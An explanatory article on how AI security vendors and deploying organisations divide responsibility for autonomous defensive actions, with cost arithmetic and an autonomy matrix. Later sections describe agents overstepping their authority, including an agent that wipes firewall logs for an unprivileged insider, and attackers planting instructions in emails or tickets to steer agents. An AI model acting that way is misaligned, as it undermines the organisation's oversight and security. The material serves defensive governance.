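# How AI vendors and deploying organisations share responsibility for autonomous response

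## What is an autonomous response, and who is involved in it?

An autonomous response is a defensive action that a security system chooses and carries out without a person approving that particular action. The system might disconnect an infected laptop from the company network, disable an account that an intruder seems to control, or block traffic to a malicious website. Any such action involves at least two organisations, the vendor that supplies the AI product or service and the deploying organisation that uses it on systems it runs. A correct action can stop an attack within seconds, but a mistaken one can lock out a legitimate user or halt a working service just as fast. The vendor and the deploying organisation may then disagree about which of them should have prevented the mistake.

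### One alert, from detection to recovery

Spotting and stopping attacks is usually the job of a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors an organisation's computers, sorts alerts by urgency, investigates the worrying ones and responds to attacks. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) surveyed 444 practitioners for the SANS Institute, a security training company. Nearly all reported that their centre sorts and escalates alerts, and about 94% reported even the least common activities, such as staging mock attacks on their own defences. Most alerts come from software. When asked what sets off a response, 86% of practitioners named warnings from endpoint security, the protective software on individual laptops and servers, 78% named automated alerts from the central log system, and 77% named reports from users.

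Suppose the endpoint software on an accountant's laptop flags a program that is copying saved passwords and connecting to an unfamiliar address. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would class this as so far only an event, which is an observable occurrence that involves computing assets. It counts as an incident if it actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, or if it breaks or threatens to break security policy or law. The program could be a thief's tool or a password manager that the IT department is rolling out overnight.

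To find out, an analyst pulls sign-in records and network logs from several tools and compares the address with lists of known malicious ones. The next step is to decide whether to isolate the laptop, keep watching, or close the alert as a false positive, meaning legitimate activity that the system flagged as an attack. Isolation is a form of containment: it stops an attack from spreading but does not remove the malicious program. Someone still has to clean the machine, change the stolen passwords and reconnect the laptop. If the alert was false, someone has to undo the isolation (a rollback). NIST groups this work under three functions: Detect (finding and analysing a possible attack), Respond (acting on it) and Recover (restoring what it damaged).

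The steps take time when people do them. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that 40% of organisations typically get from detection to scoping or containing a confirmed threat within minutes, 38% within hours, and only 3% within seconds.

### Playbooks and agents

Security systems took action without human approval long before generative AI. A firewall blocks any traffic that matches a rule. Orchestration tools run playbooks, which are scripts such as "if an attachment matches known malware, delete the message and open a ticket". In both cases a person chose the action when writing the rule, and the software only checks whether the condition holds. An engineer can read the script and predict what it will do. A playbook is therefore only a borderline case of autonomous response, even though nobody approves each action before it runs.

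An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by calling other software tools. Given the alert about the laptop, it might query the sign-in logs, look for other machines that contacted the same address, read the IT department's tickets, and choose between isolating the laptop, disabling the accountant's account, doing both, or waking someone up. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the software consultancy Dariel, argues in IT-Online that this ability to combine evidence and choose between actions is what generative AI adds to the older tools. He estimates that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering such evidence before starting to judge it.

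Nobody has written down the right action for the exact mix of evidence the agent is responding to, so the deploying organisation has to decide beforehand about whole classes of action. The agent also reads emails, logs and tickets, and Slankamenac warns that attackers can plant instructions in them. An attacker can deliberately trigger a playbook too, but cannot make it do anything outside its script.

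A product may combine the two kinds of automation, using machine learning to detect an attack and a fixed script to contain it. Of the organisations in Lemon's survey, 76% used predefined playbooks to automate the path from detection to response and 36% used machine learning.

### The parties

ShanShan Pa, a compliance specialist writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and audit, compares the AI supply chain to the car trade. The model maker is like the manufacturer because it trains the underlying model and sets its basic abilities and limits. A company that builds an application on that model is like a dealership or rental firm, responsible for following the manufacturer's terms and for what it adds. The customer is like the driver.

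In security, the company in the middle is normally the vendor of the defensive product, which connects the model to detection software and to tools that can isolate machines. Some vendors train their own models and so fill both roles. A managed service provider, which runs some or all of a SOC for other organisations, may also be involved. Crowley lists round-the-clock monitoring among the functions that organisations most often outsource, frequently for off-hours cover or for a first look at alerts before their own staff take over. The analyst looking at the accountant's laptop at ten past two in the morning may therefore work for neither the vendor nor the deploying organisation.

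The people affected by an outage are easier to overlook. If the laptop was running the monthly payroll overnight, they include the accountant and every employee who is paid late. They did not choose the product, and most will never learn that it exists.

### What a sound action requires

Five things must be in place before the system can isolate that laptop and be right to do so. They come from different parties, and any one can be missing even when the other four are present.

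| Term | Meaning | If only this is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | The product's technical ability to recognise an attack and act on it | The system may isolate laptops, and can, but mistakes the new password manager for a thief's tool |
| Context | What the system must know about the organisation: which assets matter, what depends on them, what changes are planned | The system correctly spots an intruder and isolates the laptop in the middle of the payroll run, with no record that payroll depends on it |
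| Mandate | The organisation's decision that the system may act for a stated purpose under stated conditions, with a named person answering for it | An engineer switched the feature on with sensible settings, but no one in charge ever accepted the risk |
| Authority | The actions the organisation permits, and the assets on which it permits them | Management wants fast containment, but nobody has said whether that includes the finance department's laptops |
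| Access | What the system's credentials technically let it do | Everyone agreed to the isolation, but the system's account lacks the permission to carry it out |

The mandate is a business decision, and authority is the list of permissions that follows from it. Slankamenac describes leadership deciding which processes the organisation must not interrupt and which allow immediate action, and accepting that perhaps one or two percent of those actions will be false positives that someone reverses by hand. Security specialists then turn that decision into settings.

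An agent can have more access than authority, which is dangerous because the mismatch goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. For example, an organisation can instruct an agent not to disable a privileged account without approval. Slankamenac says the agent will probably comply, but if the rule really matters, the agent should not have that permission unless the workflow forces an approval step. DIGIT describes similar guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), under which each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by the security vendor Illumio, in which about a quarter said an AI agent had started an action that nobody had approved. The question covered all kinds of AI agents, so it does not measure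 how often defensive products do this.

### The cloud shared responsibility model

The cloud shared responsibility model is the usual starting point for dividing security work between a supplier and a customer. A company that rents computing from a provider such as Amazon Web Services relies on the provider to secure the infrastructure, but must itself secure whatever it puts there. The provider is responsible if a thief takes a disk from the data centre, while the customer is responsible if it leaves a database open to the public. According to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), many early customers misunderstood this and assumed the provider was safeguarding their data.

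The shared responsibility model works because one party controls each layer of the technology, and the provider does not normally change the customer's layer on its own judgement. Pa considers it a highly relevant blueprint for AI. It works well enough for a chatbot, where the model maker secures the AI model, the platform secures the application, and the customer controls what goes in and checks what comes out.

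That last duty is difficult to apply to an autonomous response. Pa relies on human judgement over the system's output, especially where the stakes are high, but an autonomous response has no pause between output and effect in which the customer could exercise that judgement. By the time anyone reads the system's reasoning, the laptop is already off the network. The deploying organisation therefore has to do any checking earlier, when it sets the limits, or later, when it reviews the result.

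With autonomous response, the layers of the technology stack also no longer correspond to separate parties. When the system isolates the accountant's laptop, the vendor's product classifies the program as malicious, but the customer owns the machine and granted the permissions. The size of the harm depends on a payroll schedule that only the customer knows. SiliconANGLE's analysts therefore propose dividing responsibility by the steps of the decision instead of by layer: what the business intended, who gave the system authority, what action it took, what the consequence was, and who handles recovery. They want a named owner for each step and each handoff before the system goes live.

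They also separate three words that people often use as synonyms. Responsibility means performing a task or operating a control, accountability means answering for the result, and liability means bearing the cost. A vendor may be responsible for running the isolation feature while the customer remains accountable for the late wages, and the contract may assign the cost to someone else. The distinction is useful, but the assumption that the customer is accountable deserves some suspicion because SiliconANGLE discloses that many of the companies it covers are sponsors or clients. Its case for mapping the decision doesn't depend on that assumption.

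### How far organisations use it in 2026

Surveys give a rough answer at best, because they often don't distinguish AI that investigates from AI that acts, or AI from automation in general. The SANS surveys come closest to being independent, although vendors sponsor some of them.

Lemon found in late 2025 that 13% of organisations had fully integrated automated response, down from 16% a year earlier. Another 66% had partly integrated it, and 15% had not integrated it at all. He suspects that caution about false positives and business disruption explains the fall in full integration. These figures cover every kind of automation, including playbooks, so they overstate how much AI does on its own.

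AI is now common in SOCs, but mostly as an assistant. Crowley found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had those tools built into a defined workflow. The closest SANS figure for autonomy comes from *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), which drew on 536 respondents whose organisations all used AI or planned to. In that survey, 39% named automated incident response as a use of AI, but that figure does not show whether a person approved the actions. Among those already using AI for security, 7% described their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight, which is around 5% of the whole sample. By comparison, 37% said they were confident in AI's incident-response decisions without human interaction, so far more respondents seem to trust autonomous response than use it. Bromiley works for a security vendor, which, if anything, might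 have tilted the survey towards higher numbers.

Vendors' own surveys produce larger figures, often for something other than containment:

- The security software company Securonix surveyed 1,000 professionals in four countries. In Securonix's *Human-Governed AI Emerges as the Preferred Model for UK Security Operations* (2026), 13% of UK respondents used fully autonomous AI without human approval, the lowest share of the four. Across all countries, 53% preferred to keep a person in the loop.
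- Illumio's headline is that 70% of organisations let AI take decisions that needed human approval a year earlier, but those decisions are not specifically defensive ones. According to TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves*, 32% let AI run investigations without human oversight.
- Dropzone AI, which sells AI investigation tools, reports that 39% use AI for autonomous investigations, as ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* relates. An investigation can end without touching the suspect machine.
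- Arctic Wolf, a managed security provider, asked about trust. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Arctic Wolf Report Highlights Growing Trust Gap as AI Adoption Accelerates*, 53% of 1,350 respondents trusted AI with narrow actions such as blocking a malicious address at the firewall.

The figures suggest that a minority of organisations, probably between one in twenty and one in six, let AI act without approval. The upper end is a guess, because Securonix's UK release gives no figure for the other three countries.

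Official sources also treat autonomous response as still emerging. A World Economic Forum white paper, summarised in Help Net Security's *Security teams are turning to AI to survive alert overload* (2026), found that 77% of organisations were using AI in cybersecurity, but security teams were only starting to test agents that carry out selected actions. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), names automated mitigation and response as one of three ways AI could help defenders. Futurescot reports that the NCSC's national defence plan presents defence by AI agents as a vision for the future. The announced capabilities include automated workflows for blocking known malicious domains and networks across the country, and CPO Magazine describes the plan as far from complete.

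## Why must the deploying organisation supply the context?

Whether to isolate a machine depends on how likely the attack is, how much harm it would do and how much harm the isolation would do. The vendor can usually judge the likelihood better, but only the deploying organisation knows how much harm the isolation would do. Without that information, the product has to treat a spare laptop and the company's billing server as if isolating them did equal harm.

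### What the vendor can see

Endpoint software sends the vendor a running record, called telemetry, of which programs start on a machine, which files they open and which addresses they contact. The vendor compares this record with known attack patterns and with what has happened at its other customers.

Microsoft reports that attackers compromised a high-value asset in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, in which a person directs the intrusion. One such asset is a domain controller, the server that checks sign-ins on a company's Windows network. A single company could not have worked out that figure from its own records, because it doesn't see the attacks on Microsoft's other customers.

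In one attack that Microsoft describes, an intruder remotely scheduled a task on a domain controller. The task ran a standard Windows tool to copy the database of users' password hashes, and the intruder deleted the task shortly afterwards to hide the traces. Administrators also create remote tasks and run that tool, but Microsoft's security product, Defender, could recognise the combination as preparation for credential theft because it was unusual for that organisation and the machine was a domain controller.

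Vendors can often work out a machine's technical role, which is one kind of context, without help. In *About asset tags*, the security software company Hunters says its product labels a machine as a mail server if Microsoft's Exchange software is running from its usual folder. Exchange looks much the same at every company, so the vendor can write that rule once for all its customers. Vendors can also add rules quickly when attackers change targets. In September 2025, Microsoft introduced a category for SharePoint document servers in response to recent vulnerabilities.

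### What the vendor usually cannot see

The vendor's telemetry can show that a server runs a database and accepts connections from forty other machines. It doesn't show that the database produces the company's invoices, that the warehouse can't ship anything without an invoice number, or that a contract obliges the company to keep the service running. It also doesn't show that the IT department plans to move the whole system to new hardware on Saturday night. A migration can look a lot like ransomware, since both rewrite thousands of files quickly. If another machine on the same network runs the alarm on a chemical tank, the vendor may see only an old Windows computer that rarely does anything.

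Analysts at the managed security provider Secureworks can isolate customers' machines. Secureworks' *Configure Endpoint Proactive Response Policy Using Tags* makes customers responsible for labelling those machines, because the analysts do not know what a customer intends with new assets. Even experienced analysts who can phone the customer need this information supplied, so a more capable AI model in their place would need it too.

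Other suppliers divide responsibility in a similar way. In TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, a co-founder of the security company Mondoo argues that before an agent changes a system, it needs information about which services the change affects, what depends on them and what could happen if something fails. Oracle lists criticality and operational dependency among the factors that determine how much harm a weakness could do, and assigns business continuity to the customer. Suppliers benefit from giving customers more of the work, but they also can't look up what a day without invoices would cost a customer.

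### The arithmetic of one alert

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *L* the loss if a real attack goes ahead, and *C* the cost of isolating the machine. Isolation costs *C* whether or not the attack is real. Doing nothing costs *L* only if the attack is real, so its average cost is *p* × *L*. Isolation is therefore worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *L*.

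The figures below are invented.

| | Laptop | Billing server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of isolation (*C*) | $200 | $400,000 |
| Loss from a real attack (*L*) | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Threshold for isolating (*C* ÷ *L*) | 0.4% | 40% |
| Expected loss from doing nothing when *p* = 5% | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| Average result of isolating when *p* = 5% | $2,300 saved | $350,000 lost |

The same alert and evidence justify isolating the laptop but not the server. An attack on the server would cost 20 times as much as one on the laptop, but isolating the server costs 2,000 times as much as isolating the laptop, and the vendor has no way of knowing that.

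Suppose the product treats both machines alike and raises a hundred such alerts on laptops and a hundred on billing servers across the vendor's customers. About five in each group are real. If the product isolates every machine, the laptop isolations cost $20,000 and prevent $250,000 of losses, while the server isolations cost $40 million and prevent only $5 million. If the vendor raises the threshold to 40% to avoid the server isolations, the product also ignores all the laptop alerts, which saves customers $20,000 but exposes them to the $250,000 of losses.

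No single threshold is right for both machines. With a compromise threshold of 10%, the product would still ignore a laptop alert at 5%, and it would isolate a billing server at 20%, where isolation costs $400,000 and doing nothing costs $200,000 on average.

The policy saves more money than it costs, even though 95 of the hundred laptop isolations are false positives. A company that allowed only the one or two percent of false positives that Slankamenac suggested in IT-Online would let through many attacks on its laptops that it could have stopped cheaply. But the $200 estimate may be too low if the same accountant loses access to her laptop every week and starts working on a personal one. The organisation has to judge that cost as well.

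The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Isolation prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, because the intruder has already copied some of the data, both thresholds double, to 0.8% and 80%. If it prevents less than 40% of the loss, isolating the billing server never pays, even when the attack is certain.
- Someone knows *p*. Many products give a severity such as "high", which is not a probability. In this example an error in *p* matters surprisingly little, because the two decisions stay the same whether the true figure is 2% or 10%.
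- The only choices are isolating the machine and doing nothing. Blocking a single suspicious connection might cost far less than isolating the server and prevent most of the same loss.
- *C* is constant. If the monthly billing run finished yesterday, an outage tonight might cost only $20,000. The server's threshold then falls to 2%, and the same 5% alert justifies isolating it.

In this example, knowing the date of the billing run would change the decision, but doubling the estimate of *p* would not. The vendor is the natural source for *p*. It can also help with *L*, since it has seen what attackers do after they break in. The deploying organisation has to supply *C* and any part of *L* that depends on its own business.

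### How context reaches the product

Organisations keep this information in several kinds of record. An asset inventory lists machines, accounts and software, often in a configuration management database. Criticality labels rank those items. A dependency map records which services fail when a given machine stops, and a change calendar records planned work. Microsoft and Darktrace, whose products can both contain attacks without approval, collect this information in different ways.

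Microsoft's *Overview of critical asset management* describes a system that uses built-in rules to assign initial criticality labels, which the customer can correct. The labels have four levels, from low to very high. By default, Microsoft rates a domain controller as very high, a server that hosts virtual machines as high, a backup or mail server as medium, and a DNS server (which translates website names into network addresses) as low. The rules also cover accounts and rate a senior finance executive's account as very high. A rule added in May 2026 identifies computers that senior executives often use. Some labels change with use. For example, a laptop that opens a document containing certain cloud access keys rises to high, then returns to its earlier level after five consecutive days without accessing such a file.

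These rules describe technical roles and job titles. The built-in device rules have no category for billing, payroll or a production line. The account rules include a "Billing Administrator", but this label applies to a person who can do tasks such as updating payment information. It doesn't identify the server that sends the invoices.

To protect that server, the customer has to set the level by hand or write a query, such as one that labels every device with a certain naming pattern. The customer can also connect an outside inventory, such as ServiceNow's, and the product will label assets from it that meet certain criteria. Some assets match a built-in rule but fall below its threshold. According to Microsoft's *Review and classify critical assets*, these stay in a "Pending Approval" list until someone at the customer reviews them. Microsoft rates the whole effort as medium and expects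 the customer's IT and security teams to run it.

Darktrace's product learns which connections are normal for each device and for similar devices, and Darktrace says the product can respond by allowing only those. A billing server under this restriction could keep exchanging its usual traffic with the warehouse while the product blocked an intruder's new connections. This lowers *C* compared with isolating the server, and nobody has to explain what the server does. But the restriction could also block legitimate work that happens rarely, such as a year-end run or a migration, because that work also departs from the normal pattern.

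Darktrace's marketing page *Exposure management capabilities* says the product also scores every asset for its potential impact, damage, weakness, exposure and difficulty of compromise. The page does not compare the damage scores with the cost of real outages. The customer can add its own knowledge by restricting the product to certain devices, times or events, and by tagging devices. Cisco's *Darktrace /NETWORK* documents an automated step that lets another system add tags, so a company could have its inventory system tag every payroll machine.

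Dependencies and planned changes are harder to convey than labels. Microsoft's product maps connections between assets. One of these maps, which Microsoft calls a blast radius analysis, traces how an attacker could move from a compromised machine to critical targets, which helps in estimating *L*. It doesn't show which business services a mistaken isolation would interrupt, and only the customer can map those. Timing is also hard to convey, because a permanent label of "high" is the same on the night of the payroll run as on every other night of the month. Darktrace's time restrictions could express the difference, provided someone in finance tells the security team when payroll runs.

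### A critical label can have opposite effects

Most criticality labels rank *L*, the harm that would follow if an attacker took over the asset. Microsoft defines its levels by the consequences of compromise, and the security vendor Trend Micro calls an asset critical if its compromise would have severe consequences such as business interruption. A high *L* is a reason to act sooner, and Microsoft uses the label that way. On the most sensitive servers, Defender can block behaviour that would count as only a weak signal elsewhere.

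By contrast, a high *C* is a reason to act later or to ask first. Secureworks customers, for example, can indicate a high *C* by attaching the tag "critical_no_response" to important infrastructure, and Secureworks analysts will then ask permission before isolating it.

Both uses are sensible, but they conflict if an organisation labels an asset "critical" in one inventory and uses that inventory for both kinds of product. If *L* and *C* both double, the threshold doesn't move. A low label can mislead too. Microsoft rates DNS servers as low by default, yet if a small company has only one and the product isolates it, hardly anyone there will be able to open a website. A better inventory would have separate entries for the harm if an attacker controls an important asset and the cost per hour if it stops.

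### Why the context is missing or wrong

Inventories go out of date whenever someone adds a server or gives an old one a new job. Secureworks customers choose between two policies, and the choice determines which mistake can happen when a machine hasn't been tagged. Under one policy, analysts may isolate every asset except those the customer has tagged as off limits, so they may isolate a new, untagged billing server just as they would a laptop. Under the other, analysts may isolate only the assets the customer has tagged as approved, so a new laptop goes without fast containment until someone tags it.

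Labels that depend on naming patterns have a similar weakness. If a rule marks every server whose name starts with "FIN" as critical, and a contractor calls the new billing server "TEST-04" because it began as a test, the rule will miss it. People can also remove a tag for a good reason and never restore it. When Secureworks gets permission by telephone to isolate a protected machine, it first removes the protective tag. The customer may put the tag back after cleaning up, but could easily forget after a night spent dealing with an intrusion.

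Criticality labels lose their value when every asset is rated critical. The manager of a system suffers if a security tool shuts it down, but loses nothing by asking for a very high rating. If managers in fifty departments do this, the product is back to treating all machines alike. Microsoft's rules can add to the problem. An asset that matches several rules takes the highest level among them, so an extra rule can raise its level but never lower it. Axonius' *Asset Criticality Management*, the documentation of an asset inventory product, describes four levels and a further "Crown Jewel" mark. A top category like that helps only if someone limits how many assets can be in it. Asking each manager for the dollar cost of a day's outage may work better than asking for a level, since a finance department can challenge a number.

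Other teams often have the information. Finance knows when payroll runs, facilities staff know which computer monitors the tank, and the database team knows about Saturday's migration. But they may not think of a server move as a security matter. When Microsoft first let customers record how valuable a machine was to them, it said the extra context would help bridge the gap between security and IT teams. A field in a product only helps if the other teams have a reason to fill it in. The simplest remedy is to add a step to the approval process for planned work, so that nobody can schedule a migration without notifying the security team.

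Some organisations may also hesitate to hand over what amounts to a list of their best targets. The concern is reasonable, since Microsoft warns that attackers go after IT administrators' computers to obtain an inventory of systems and to manipulate asset records. Manipulation could be worse than theft, because an intruder who could attach Secureworks' "critical_no_response" tag to a compromised machine would delay its isolation. People who can edit the labels therefore need as much protection as firewall administrators.

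Withholding the list also has drawbacks. The product will infer many of the technical targets anyway, so secrecy mostly hides the business systems, and those are where it is most likely to make the wrong decision about isolating a machine. Some detections also depend on the customer's labels. Microsoft says customers must tag sensitive accounts for certain warnings to work, including those about changes to sensitive groups.

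An organisation can give the vendor enough context without explaining why each asset matters. The vendor needs to know that it must ask before isolating a server, but not that the server holds the plans for a merger. Secureworks lets customers choose their own tag names, so a tag need not reveal why a server matters. An organisation can also start by identifying the machines that matter least. Microsoft gives the example of automatically isolating public kiosks when the product detects serious malware. A list of kiosks and meeting-room computers is of little use to a thief, but it lets the product act quickly on assets where a mistake would do little harm. For the billing server, the organisation still has to choose between revealing some of the server's value and having a person decide every time.

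### Can the AI work it out for itself?

An AI that can investigate an intrusion can often also work out which machines matter because of their technical role. A product that detects Exchange running on a machine can identify it as a mail server without human input, and it will also detect new mail servers that the customer's inventory has missed. Trend Micro's product re-evaluates criticality every day, more often than most people would update a spreadsheet. An organisation that hasn't labelled its machines is probably better off with inferred labels than with none.

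Microsoft and Trend Micro explain how their products assign levels, but they don't publish how often the levels are right. Microsoft's 78% figure describes what attackers go after, so it doesn't measure accuracy. The vendors' instructions suggest that the levels can be too low or too high. Microsoft tells customers to look for valuable assets that are not obvious from their type, such as machines that hold sensitive credentials, and notes that a domain controller may not be critical to a particular business. Trend Micro lets customers replace a level they think is inaccurate, and urges them to connect as many data sources as possible because the inference depends on them.

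A customer can check the product's labels by picking fifty systems, asking their managers what a day's outage would cost without showing them the labels, and comparing the answers with the labels. The number of expensive systems that the product rated as unimportant is a better measure than the average agreement, because with the invented figures above, one mistaken isolation of the billing server costs as much as 2,000 mistaken isolations of laptops.

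There is also reason to expect inference from telemetry to fail on exactly those systems, because traffic is only a rough guide to importance. A billing server may sit almost idle for 29 days and then process the whole month's income on the 30th, while a busy web server may have three identical copies ready to take over. Microsoft says that losing a VMware vCenter server, which manages virtual machines, might not halt everything because companies often have a spare. That is enough for a default rating, but the effect of isolating a particular company's server depends on whether that company has a spare.

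A language model could do better if it had access to tickets, contracts, calendars and notes from past outages. It might find that payroll runs on the 28th and that last year's failure delayed everyone's wages. The deploying organisation would still supply the context, but as documents instead of labels. It would have to give the model access, keep the documents accurate and check the model's conclusions. Planted text is a risk here too, because an intruder who can open a ticket could describe a compromised server as too important to isolate.

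The most promising use of inference seems to be having the AI draft the labels and cite the records behind each one, while a person confirms the few where a mistake could be very expensive. But even an AI that read company documents perfectly would not find all the answers in them. Late wages, for example, mean overtime for the payroll staff, which a model can estimate. They also mean that some employees may be unable to pay their rent on time, and the AI can't look up how much weight the company gives to that until someone in charge has decided.

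## How does an organisation decide what the system may do?

Once someone in charge has decided how much a late payroll matters, the organisation has to turn that judgement into permissions that software can follow. It must separately decide the mandate, the authority that follows from it, and the autonomy level, or how independently the system may use that authority.

Suppose a company is worried about ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. Its directors might agree that the system should stop an outbreak at any hour, even if it wrongly isolates a few laptops. An engineer who receives this mandate still doesn't know whether the system may isolate servers, or whether it should wait for an analyst's approval.

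People often make one of these decisions and assume that it covers the others. A director who approves "automated containment" may imagine someone confirming each action, while the engineer leaves that step out because it would slow the response. Making the decisions separately also makes them easier to revise. After a week with many false positives, the company could still let the system isolate laptops but require approval each time, as it did before, instead of switching the feature off.

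Many organisations use generative AI for security work without a policy. In Bromiley's survey, 41% used it under a strict policy, and 39% used it informally with no policy.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

The Security Autonomy Matrix is a template for recording these decisions. It has one row for each security workflow in which an AI takes actions that would be damaging or hard to reverse if wrong. Each row sets a separate level of autonomy for each of five classes of action, so the same agent can have full autonomy for one class and none for another.

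| Class | What it covers | Example | Effect of a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read | Querying data | Looking up the accountant's recent sign-ins | Changes nothing, but broad access can expose sensitive data |
| Write | A change that the AI can itself reverse in the same system | Isolating a laptop, disabling an account | Recoverable at a price, once someone notices |
| Send | Communicating outside the team that runs the agent | Emailing the accountant | Nobody can unsend a message |
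| Spend | Committing money, credits or cloud capacity | Renting extra storage for logs | The budget may be gone before anyone looks |
| Delete | Removing something that only a saved copy or a rebuild can bring back | Ending a running program, purging email | May be permanent |

The matrix has five autonomy levels, adapted from the scale for self-driving cars:

- L0 (Manual): a person does all the work.
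- L1 (Advisory): the AI recommends or drafts, and a person performs every action.
- L2 (Supervised): the AI performs the action after a person approves it.
- L3 (Conditional): the AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles the exceptions.
- L4 (Independent): the AI acts alone, and a person audits the results afterwards.

Autonomous response begins at L3. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC's advice of August 2026 uses a coarser scale, in which people either approve actions beforehand, monitor the agent and intervene, or don't review its actions at all. Approval beforehand corresponds to L2. The other two have no exact equivalent, because L3 doesn't require anyone to be watching and even L4 requires an audit.

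To tell a write from a delete, the organisation lists every change that an action makes and asks whether the AI could undo each one in the same system, with the authority it already has. Isolating a laptop is a write, because the AI can reconnect it. Ending a program is a delete, because this erases whatever the program held in memory, which may be the only evidence of what an intruder did. Quarantining a file is also a delete, even though staff can usually restore the file, because restoring it depends on a saved copy that the product discards after some days. A backup does not turn a delete into a write, because any team could then reclassify a dangerous action by adding one, and the classification would be wrong whenever the backup failed.

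This test has a weakness, which is that it looks only at the technical state of the system. The AI can reconnect the billing server in a second, but it can't give the warehouse back a day without invoices. Isolating the server is still a write, just like isolating a spare laptop. The rest of the row therefore has to account for the difference in cost:

- The accountable person answers for the AI's actions, and only this person may grant it more autonomy.
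- The gate is the point at which a person approves, overrides or rolls back an action. Its position depends on the blast radius and on whether someone could undo the action faster than the damage spreads.
- The residual risk is the harm that could still happen, recorded together with the safeguard that limits it.
- The reevaluation trigger lists the events that reopen the decision, such as a run of mistakes or a change of AI model.

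Every row also has an expiry date. When it passes, any level above L2 drops to L2 until the accountable person renews the row based on the AI's recent record. The matrix comes with invented examples and no data on how organisations fare when they use it.

### A complete row for ransomware

The row below is for an invented company with 2,000 laptops. Its system has spent three months at L2, where an analyst had to approve each isolation, and the system was usually right.

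| Column | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Workflow | Isolating computers that show signs of ransomware. It starts when the endpoint software reports, with high confidence, that a program is encrypting files. |
| Autonomy by action class | **Read L4:** endpoint records, sign-in logs, asset inventory, change calendar. **Write L3:** isolates laptops and desktop computers, at most five per incident and 20 per day, for up to 12 hours each. **Send L1:** drafts a message to the user, which the help desk sends. **Delete L2:** ends the suspicious program once an analyst approves. |
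| Exclusions from Write L3 | Servers, and finance laptops while payroll is running, need approval. For the computer that runs the chemical tank's alarm, the system may only recommend isolation. |
| Accountable person | The chief operating officer, by name. The SOC manager runs the workflow from day to day. |
| Gate | The on-call incident lead approves a sixth computer, any server, and any finance laptop during payroll. Every isolation pages the lead, and the help desk can release a computer. |
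| Residual risk and safeguard | A wrong isolation could interrupt urgent work, so the help desk answers release requests at all hours. An outbreak could spread past the fifth computer before the lead responds, so a deputy gets the page after five minutes. |
| Reevaluation trigger and expiration | Isolation of an excluded computer without approval; wrong isolations costing more than $10,000 in a quarter; an outbreak that reaches the cap; a new AI model; a change to the payroll system. Expires after six months. |

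The cap mainly limits the damage from faulty detection. If an update made the product mistake a common program for ransomware, it could isolate all 2,000 laptops. At the invented cost of $200 each, that would cost $400,000, as much as isolating the billing server. With the cap, the same fault costs at most $1,000 per incident and $4,000 per day. The daily limit matters because a fault could appear as hundreds of small incidents, each below the cap of five. In a real outbreak, though, the sixth laptop has to wait for a person while the ransomware keeps running. Reaching the cap in a real attack is therefore as good a reason to reopen the decision as a string of false positives.

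The time limit involves a similar trade-off. If nobody reviews an isolation, a limit stops a mistaken one from disrupting the user's work for a week, but it also lets an intruder back in. Darktrace describes a January 2026 attack on a healthcare organisation by the ransomware group World Leaks. Darktrace's product blocked suspicious connections at first, but the attack continued after the temporary blocks expired. A time limit should therefore be longer than the longest period when nobody can review the isolation. Twelve hours covers a night but not a weekend, so this row works only if the on-call lead is available at weekends.

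A limit in dollars is closer to what the company cares about than a count of mistakes. The $10,000 trigger is equal to 50 wrongly isolated laptops, while the matrix's sample row for isolation is much stricter, with two false isolations in a quarter as the signal to return to L2 or stay there. Isolating a laptop can be worthwhile even when 95 of every 100 isolations are mistaken, but a trigger of two would end such a policy within days. Two mistakes are still worth investigating, since they may show that a "high-confidence" detection is less reliable than its label implies.

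Dropping to L2 when a row expires is a safe default for most workflows, but here it means that the response to a ransomware attack at three in the morning has to wait for approval. If an executive forgets to renew the row, the company loses its fastest overnight protection. The reminder should go out weeks ahead, and the expiry date should fall on a working day.

Official advice supports starting with laptops. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, recommends first using agents for cyber defence in clearly defined, lower-risk cases and keeping human approval for high-impact actions. The NCSC suggests trying agents during office hours before running them at night or at weekends. This delays the benefit against ransomware, because a system that acts alone is most useful when no staff are working.

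### Why a written instruction does not limit access

Suppose the company writes the row only into the agent's prompt: isolate no more than five computers, and never touch the tank alarm. To isolate a computer, the language model produces a request, which the software around it passes to the endpoint product along with a credential. The endpoint product then checks whether the credential permits isolation. The prompt can influence only the model's request. If the model produces a request to isolate the alarm computer and the credential allows it, the endpoint product will disconnect the alarm.

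The model may make that request because it misunderstood the instruction, or because someone persuaded it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to the whole file system. An insider who doesn't belong to the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow both. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, where a person with few rights gets a more privileged agent to act for them. The logs can then look legitimate, since they record a trusted agent using its own identity.

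An agent can also lose instructions during a long task, because the software may compress earlier text to make room and drop a constraint in the process. As Turner relates, the NCSC therefore suggests repeating critical instructions. It also warns that an agent has no common sense and may take a goal literally, and it tells organisations "do not rely on prompting alone". A good prompt is still worth writing because it makes bad requests rarer and sets out when the agent should stop and ask, but it can't guarantee anything about the bad requests that remain.

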